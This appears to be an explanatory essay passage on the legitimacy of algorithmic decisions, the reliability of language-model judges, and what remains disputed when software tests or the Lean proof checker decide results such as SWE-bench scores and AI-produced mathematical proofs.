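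In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the human a larger role. Their 223 participants read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Either AI decided alone who should get a warning letter, or it advised a civil servant who decided. This time, having a human decide made a large difference, accounting for 32% of the variation in how able participants thought the decision-maker was and 18% in how benevolent. Fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

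The most likely explanation for the different results is that people distinguish between someone who makes the decision and someone who supervises a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is also why their results differ from the loan study's. The explanation is uncertain because the two studies by Yurrita's team also differed in subject and in what they measured. If it is right, a rule like Texas's, which sends essays to a human scorer when the software has low confidence, may improve the scores without reassuring many parents.

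Research that Wang and colleagues cite shows that human reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make decisions less accurate when they intervene. An employer could therefore make its system more acceptable by adding a reviewer who has no effect on its decisions or makes them worse.

None of these experiments tested a machine that measures something. A hiring system has to judge whom an employer should want, which can't be measured. In baseball, players can appeal from the human umpire to a machine that measures where the pitch went, and most of the arguments about pitch location have stopped. People may want a human to make decisions they think require judgement and a machine to make those they think require measurement.

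### Does a fair procedure make up for losing?

Kim did not get the loan in any version of the story, and the job seekers chose between systems before any system had judged them. These designs isolate the effect of procedure, but they cannot show how it compares with the effect of getting the result one wants.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users real posts on divisive topics, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers randomly chose both the decision and who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants' answers to five questions, on matters such as trust and fairness, gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

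The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. The other differences between processes were too small for a study of this size to detect. Agreement with the decision mattered far more. The gap between people who most strongly disagreed and those who most strongly agreed was about 7.4 points.

That ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. The 7.4 points are the gap between the two ends of the five-point agreement scale. One step on the scale was worth 1.9 points, about the same as replacing the algorithm with experts. One of the five questions also asked directly whether participants were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision. The researchers had looked for posts that people disagreed about, so there was more disagreement for a procedure to overcome than there would be with obvious spam.

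In Pan's study, people who disliked a decision marked the expert panel down about as much as the algorithm. If a good procedure helps people accept a loss, they should have marked the experts down less, although a study with 93 participants could have missed a modest difference. Wang and colleagues cite older psychological research in which fair procedures mattered most to people who had received a bad outcome. The two findings may both be right, because Pan's participants were bystanders who had lost nothing themselves.

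A reputation for neutrality wasn't enough to make people trust the algorithm either. Just over half of the participants chose it as the most impartial of the four, but 34% called it the least trustworthy and only 30% called it the most trustworthy. Participants who called it the least trustworthy often said that it lacked human understanding or performed badly.

### Having an appeal and using one

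In the loan study, letting Kim appeal made the procedure seem fairer and accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the study's other features left unexplained. Ratings did not differ significantly between letting Kim send new information to the same system and having a different person decide again. Explanations had a large effect on whether people thought the bank had informed Kim properly, but no clear effect on how fair they thought the procedure was overall.

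People thought Kim had more of a say with an appeal than without one, but still not much. On a scale from −3 to 3, their rating of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.8 without an appeal to −0.8 or −0.7 with one.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a more discouraging result from a large online experiment about content moderation. None of the appeal designs tested made automated decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal form that can only restore a post cannot address most of these objections.

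The studies may conflict because reading that somebody else can appeal is different from writing an appeal to a platform you already distrust. A right to appeal can sound good on paper however it works in practice. Are (2025), in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, studied people, including activists and sex educators, who had used the platforms' automated appeals to try to recover deleted posts and accounts, and found gaps that left room for discrimination. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, asked users to design something better, and their ideas involved representation, clearer communication and compassion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that without a credible second look, people learn from appeals that "process" is a performance.

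These experiments did not track whether appeals also lead people to make more challenges. The evidence from real cases is mixed. In baseball, where failed challenges count against a team and nobody can appeal the result, the argument usually ends with the challenge. In Texas, where a rescore can only help, districts have good reason to keep requesting rescores, whether or not their trust in the scoring has fallen.

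### What people say and what they do

Wang and colleagues also asked their job seekers whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. On five-point scales, the average was 2.85 for legitimacy and 3.24 for applying. About 150 of the 1,919 job seekers thought AI hiring was illegitimate but intended to apply anyway. An employer that measured acceptance by counting applications would count them as accepting the system.

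Even people who say they intend to apply for a job may not do so, and those who need work may have little choice but to apply. Tennis players who distrust electronic line calls still have to play by them, so their compliance doesn't show trust. Low appeal rates on social media are ambiguous for the same reason.

A platform could learn more by improving its appeals for a random half of the users whose posts it removes, for example by letting them talk to the person reviewing the case. Among users who appealed and lost, it could then count how many in each half appealed again, complained elsewhere or left. These two groups would be comparable only if reviewers applied the same standard in both halves. If users who had talked to a reviewer were more likely to stop disputing the decision and keep posting, that would be much better evidence that procedure helps people accept a loss than any rating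 of Kim's imaginary bank.

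## Do language models that grade other models settle which answer is better?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers, usually those written by other models. Developers use one when no exact check exists, as with a news summary or a legal essay. The essay-scoring software in Texas learned from thousands of human scores, whereas an LLM judge often gets only a written rubric. Two judges can therefore disagree because they interpret the rubric differently, even if neither has missed anything in the answer.

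### How an answer becomes a score

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade German law exams that 12 language models and a group of people, mostly law students, had answered. The grading worked like this:

1. The judge receives the exam question, an expert's solution, the answer to be graded and a rubric with ten parts. One part covers whether the result is right, and another covers how well the answer applies the law to the facts.
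2. The judge gives points for each part.
3. Software checks the format of the judge's output, asks again if it cannot read it, and combines the points into a score out of 100.
4. The score becomes a grade on the German scale from 0 to 18. An answer with 50 points gets a 4, the lowest pass.
5. Each model's average over all the exams determines its place in the ranking.

Other judges give a single rating from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two answers. Developers also use the scores to select the best of several answers, or as the reward in training. In one common method, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average. If the judge gives every answer a 4, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

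Ties like that are common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judges to rate answers one at a time. On a five-point scale, one of the best judges rated the preferred answer higher than the rejected one in only 50% of pairs and tied the two in over 40%. Ratings of the same answer also varied by chance. Across ten ratings of each answer, even the steadiest judges gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

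One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one. If a judge would write "4" with probability 0.7 and "5" with probability 0.3, the answer scores 4.3. This removes the randomness and most ties, but it doesn't show that 4.3 is the right score.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges each mark 80 out of 100 answers as good. They agree on 70 good answers and 10 bad ones, so their raw agreement is 80%. But two judges who handed out 80 "good" marks at random would agree on about 68% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

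κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each judge had marked half the answers as good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 80% would give a kappa of 0.6.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger panels and to ordered scales, on which ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

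How well two models appear to agree can depend heavily on the statistic used. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), two language models sorting research papers agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper met one condition for inclusion. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, because 77% of the papers met the condition and much of the agreement could have been chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for such lopsided labels, was 0.79.

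Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a similar gap for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired answers with experts' preferences. A judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. If "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" are about equally common, as they describe, a judge would agree by chance a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the judges' main weakness may be recognising ties.

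### Clearer rubrics and more agreement

If judges disagree because a rubric is unclear, rewriting the unclear parts should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google.

One confusing rubric criterion, found while checking the judges, applies to medical conversations and passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, graded a response made up entirely of questions, it explained that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

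The main experiment used three datasets that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR). An editor model split the rubrics for the summaries and chat replies into separate clauses; HealthBench already had 34 criteria. Five judges then marked a fifth of the material clause by clause, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often the ten pairs of judges disagreed. The editor received the answers on which the judges had split, along with their reasons, and rewrote the most disputed clauses, 23 in total. The procedure also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed, where it could, and used no human ratings at any stage.

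The judges then scored the rest of the material with the old and new rubrics. Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite 23 randomly chosen clauses it had left unchanged.

| Dataset | Judges' agreement with each other: disputed clauses rewritten vs. original | Judges' agreement with each other: disputed clauses rewritten vs. random clauses rewritten | Judges' agreement with people: disputed clauses rewritten vs. original |
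|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns show differences in alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so the sizes of its values can't be compared across rows.

On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, which means disagreement relative to chance fell by about a sixth. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which clauses the editor rewrote. Yet the judges came no closer to the experts who had rated the summaries. The 95% interval for the change in agreement with the experts ran from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely.

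The other two datasets showed no clear effect of either kind. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero, and neither dataset met that standard. The drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was no longer significant after they corrected for running nine tests. The experiment was a weak test on HealthBench because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the material and included no examples.

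Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose a rubric says that a summary should be "complete". Three judges take this to mean every fact in the article, and two take it to mean every important fact, which is what the experts meant. If the editor writes the first reading into the rubric, all five judges will agree on the wrong reading. The judges' verdicts don't show which reading the experts meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using judges' disagreements to find the unclear clauses, and a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

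On all three datasets, the judges' verdicts were slightly closer to people's after random edits than after targeted ones, but the differences could be due to chance. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that those judges would read in the same way.

### When the answer can be checked

Judges may agree because they recognise quality or because they miss the same flaws. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Of the three rubrics, only task quality had verifiable requirements. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

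| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On task quality, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. On the other two rubrics it was 58% and 66% as high, although the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. Someone who saw only the task-quality result could not have told that the judges were applying a different standard from the human raters.

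Averaging several judges helps more than the study's headline suggests. The researchers compared each judge, and a third person, with the average of two people. On acceptable language, the correlation was roughly 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges and 0.43 for the third person. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but leaves whatever they have in common, and the researchers extrapolate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40.

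The study had only one verifiable rubric, so something else about that rubric could explain the result. Norman and colleagues also found that a checkable answer helps only judges that can work it out. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, and 0.489 on MT-Bench, where they record experts' preferences. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, did worse on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.283 compared with 0.465 on MT-Bench. Software tests and proof checkers avoid this problem by running the check themselves.

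### As good as another human grader?

Human graders of German law exams can disagree widely, so they are a modest standard for language models to beat. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On the 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for each answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

In one comparison, three people graded each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 24 points out of 100 on average. The LLM judge differed from the three graders' mean by 10.8 points on average and was neither harsher nor more lenient overall. If the graders' scores follow a bell curve, a fourth human grader would have differed from that mean by about 13 points on average. By this measure, replacing a grader with the judge would not have made the grades less reliable.

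A stricter test compared the judge with five human graders by how close each came to the grade given by the exam's author, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge did at least as well as three of the five on answers that people had written, with or without AI help, but it didn't match any of them on answers written by language models. All five of the other judges the researchers tried also did worse on machine-written answers.

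That is a problem because developers mainly use these judges to grade other models. One possible reason is that weak answers from language models are still fluent, so their style reveals less about their quality. But each human grader marked only 7 to 21 of the answers, so the test is weak evidence either way.

The case for using judges is stronger for ranking models than for grading single answers. Grading errors on single exams partly cancel out over hundreds of exams, and the six judges ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order. In the judge's grades, people who used AI also scored 15.7 points higher than those who didn't, close to the gap of about 14 points in human grades. But a bias shared by all six judges would not cancel out.

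Model judges are also cheap. Han and Kim collected 129,770 verdicts in a day for $237, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price a developer can grade every answer twice or repeat the whole evaluation with a different rubric, which would be unaffordable with physicians or law lecturers as graders.

### What changes when the judge changes?

Repeat gradings of the same answers do not always match. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets, and no judge was the best on all of them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, in 14.7% of cases, and that of the smallest judge tested in 32%.

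A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave the same verdicts on repeated runs more than 95% of the time but clearly favoured answers in one position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, picked the answer in its favoured position 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Developers can detect this bias by presenting every pair in both orders, and remove much of its effect by counting a win only when both verdicts agree.

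Changing the benchmark can change how judges rank. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench is a poor basis for ranking them because all 21 had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places.

The grading prompt also affects agreement with the physicians. When Han and Kim tried HealthBench's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, agreement fell from 0.681 to 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the disputed clauses had lowered it by only 0.023.

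A panel of judges does not remove these problems. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that one model voting repeatedly made nearly the same mistakes each time. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

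Given these findings, a developer whose model loses a comparison can dispute the result on many grounds, such as the order of the answers or the choice of benchmark. Running the evaluation again can test some of these objections. If the model still loses with the answers reversed and with other judges, the setup is harder to blame.

### Judging research proposals

Even experts find it hard to agree on some questions. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tested whether language models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

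Overall, the researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other pair 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than a coin toss, and 49% of the time afterwards. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The benchmark uses only these confident preferences, and only where the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which other researchers would agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

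The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually match between 40% and 60%, so even the best model barely beat chance. No model came close to the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimated for researchers.

Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, contrary to the rubric. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

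A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the discussion site LessWrong thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how well either would do with a week to investigate.

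### Noise or different standards?

Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science blog that the benchmark focuses on cases where people agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. The study of video refereeing similarly left out "grey zone" incidents. Focusing on agreement makes the score easier to interpret, but it also means TASTE cannot show how a judge should handle a pair on which good researchers disagree.

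The recorded discussions give some idea of why they disagree. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| They expected different results, for example about whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
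| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The first three reasons, about a third of the total, are noise that more careful reading or better information should remove. A good automated judge could help here, since software does not get tired after many proposals. Running the experiment could settle disagreements about expected results, but a judge given only the proposal can offer only a guess, like everyone else.

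No experiment will settle the disagreements over how to weight the criteria. Suppose one proposal scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another scores 3 and 4. A researcher who gives importance 70% of the weight prefers the first, by 4.1 to 3.3, while one who gives it 30% prefers the second, by 3.7 to 2.9. With equal weights the proposals tie at 3.5, a result neither researcher agrees with. When an LLM judge names a winner, its verdict depends on some weighting, even if nobody wrote it down.

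An organisation can state in the rubric how much weight each criterion gets. That settles which proposal wins under its own policy, and anyone who disagrees will have to argue about the policy. The organisation could also find out how much of a disagreement is noise by asking the same people to grade some answers again a few weeks later. Averaging more graders will help if they often contradict themselves. But if each grader is consistent and they still differ from one another, the average will hide a real difference in standards. England's exam markers could be checked in the same way.

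### Judges that hand back the hard cases

A judge model can leave a case to a person when its verdict looks doubtful, much as the Texas software does with essays it scores with low confidence. *Whose Safety?* used a simple version of this, in which people looked at papers that two models had labelled differently. They agreed with the study's main model in 29 of the 34 disagreements over whether a paper met the condition for inclusion. A check like this misses any paper that both models mislabelled in the same way.

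Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) built a more elaborate risk score for a panel's verdicts, one that needs no human labels, in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* The score rises when the panel has no clear favourite, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the other judges' answers, and when verdicts change after someone swaps the answers or rewords the rubric. The researchers accepted the half of the verdicts with the lowest scores and measured how many were wrong.

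| Dataset | Wrong among all verdicts | Wrong in the safer half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 34% | 20% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² (several criteria) | 21% | 16% |
| HaluEval (made-up content) | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 23% | 6% |

Abstaining clearly helps, but much of the benefit comes from knowing roughly how unsure the panel is. In the safer half of cases, as ranked by the best simpler measures of uncertainty, 22% of the panel's verdicts were wrong on Chatbot Arena and 8% on MMLU.

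If 34% of all the Chatbot Arena verdicts are wrong and 20% of the safer half are, then about 49% of the riskier half, which people would take over, are wrong. On those pairs the panel did about as well as a coin toss. A person who takes over one of them can only say which answer they prefer, and the next person may prefer the other one, whereas someone who takes over an MMLU question can look up the answer.

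## What remains in dispute when software tests or proof checkers decide?

A test suite is a set of small programs that run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used the proof checker Lean. Two copies of Lean will give the same verdict on a proof, which two LLM judges may not. Test suites are nearly as consistent, although a different operating system can occasionally cause a spurious failure. People can still disagree about whether the tests, or the statement that Lean checked, express what was meant.

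### A correct program that fails

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. It works like this:

1. The model gets the problem report and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with older tests that catch anything the change has broken.
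4. The model passes only if every test passes.

One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests refer to that function by name, but the problem report never mentions it. Suppose a model writes a fix that draws every diagram correctly but calls its function `read_hint`. The tests stop with an error because `get_annotation` doesn't exist, and the model fails before any diagrams are checked.

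A wrong program can pass its tests, because tests cover only some inputs. If the tests for an absolute-value function use only 0 and 3, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass, even though it returns −5 for −5 when it should return 5.

### From the model's ability to the tests

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then used the scores as a standard measure of how well their models could program. But progress slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were the cause.

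OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Problem with the task | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description does not require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
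| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved all of them and failed every flawed task would score 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that, so better programming could have raised it only slightly.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter was probably added to the software around version 4.1. This is a sign of contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

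The two flaws make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated name favours a model that has memorised it. The argument over which model programs better then becomes one about each model's training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

The audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble solving, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Similarly, appeals against removed posts don't reveal posts that were wrongly left up.

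OpenAI's next audit, of SWE-Bench Pro, did find lenient tests. OpenAI had recommended this newer benchmark, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

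A score of 80.3% is surprising if 30% of the tasks are broken. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed or remembered the missing details, or the engineers may have underestimated what a good programmer could infer from the surrounding code.

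OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming the tests. But anyone can open the diagram tool's test file and see that it requires `get_annotation`, which makes the accusation much easier to check than most complaints about an LLM judge.

### What Lean leaves to people

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but is false. It uses "natural numbers" where it should use "positive numbers", and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful. It would reject any attempted proof and accept a one-line disproof, which a careless reader might take to mean that Fermat was wrong.

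A missing condition can also make a hard statement easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that relies on how Lean subtracts natural numbers. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. The condition p + q = n could, for example, be written as (p + q) − n = 0. For n = 20, the primes 3 and 3 would then qualify, because 6 − 20 gives 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards, so the proof is trivial, and Lean correctly accepts it. Also requiring p + q to be at least n would restore the real conjecture.

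Lean itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers fixed it completely within five days of the report. Such a fault is serious, but people can quickly agree on whether it exists.

### Believing a proof without reading it

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed to walk from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, experts disagreed about the conjecture, and most would not have bet either way.

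On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts, who studies optimisation, had not looked at the argument but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Kalai, who had led a 2010 online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture, also accepted the result within days (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Jesús De Loera, another expert, was already planning a seminar to study the new results.

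The practical importance of the disproof remained open to argument. The simplex method is widely used to find the best solution under a set of constraints, and its textbook form moves from corner to corner of the solid that those constraints define. The disproof means that this form cannot always be fast. But Huiberts points out that real software differs from the textbook version, and that versions that slightly shift the constraints run in polynomial time. The smallest solid in OpenAI's construction also has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

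A similar division of labour followed when OpenAI announced on 26 October its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. By the next day Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, had compared the Lean statement with the intended result, without judging the proof. The statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler refutation had appeared.

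People still have to look for mistakes in results that lack a formal proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, three of the papers without Lean code had been found to contain a sign error, and they were then retracted, according to Xena. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

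Some mathematicians think a Lean certificate settles less than it seems to. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls this an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing, as they did with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and built on it. Hundreds of unreadable proofs arriving at once would use up the attention this requires.

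A certificate doesn't make anyone understand a proof, which is presumably why De Loera wanted a seminar. But Huiberts stopped doubting the result before any of that work of understanding had happened. Lean can settle whether the conjecture is false while people are still working out why.

### How people find misstated problems

Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes it, reports that contributors have fixed 291 misstatements. They fall into three groups:

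- The original problem was clear, but the person or software that translated it into Lean got it wrong.
- The original left out details that mathematicians take for granted.
- The original itself did not say what its source intended.

At least 83% of the misstatements were translation errors, the easiest kind for a Lean expert to fix. The collection now has 7,559 statements, but 291 divided by 7,559 is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

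People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The collection also contains over 2,000 simple test statements that should be provable if the definitions are right. AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove everything in it, and when one succeeds, a person checks how it did so. Most of these successes come from a misstatement. The method works well when a mistake makes a problem easy, as in the false version of Fermat's theorem, but it would probably miss a mistake that replaced one hard problem with another.

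Erdős Problem 978, from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, shows how a literal reading can miss the intended question. The original problem was to determine whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k−2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. When k is 3, that power is 1, so no prime may divide the value, which must then be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial can take those two values at most six times in total. A solver could therefore answer "no" in two lines without addressing the question that interested Erdős. Repeated attempts to write the problem in Lean exposed gaps like this, and the revised wording requires k to be greater than 3 and adds two more conditions.

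An unintended assumption does not always spoil a solution. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 contained one that could have made the problem easier, but the AI system Aristotle proved the result without using it.

Lean also cannot check whether a solution is new. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI and then human experts examined 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Of the 13 they counted as resolved, eight already had solutions in the literature. Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum user with a record of finding earlier solutions to problems credited to AI looked for one and found nothing.

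### When the code and the paper differ

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. Xena points out that OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. But a reader who saw a paper, a Lean file and a successful check could easily assume that it did.

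The code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the written proof. In 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give a fluid infinite speed. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof of this result does not match the written proof. The paper also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but people can still translate a particular theorem correctly.

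The theorem still holds despite the mismatch, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. A reader who wants to rely on the written argument has to check that argument separately. OpenAI had also used the formal statement in DeepMind's collection, changing only technical details such as notation, so it could hardly have tailored the statement to suit its proof. The dispute that made the news was about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American, and checking the proof in Lean can't show who is right.

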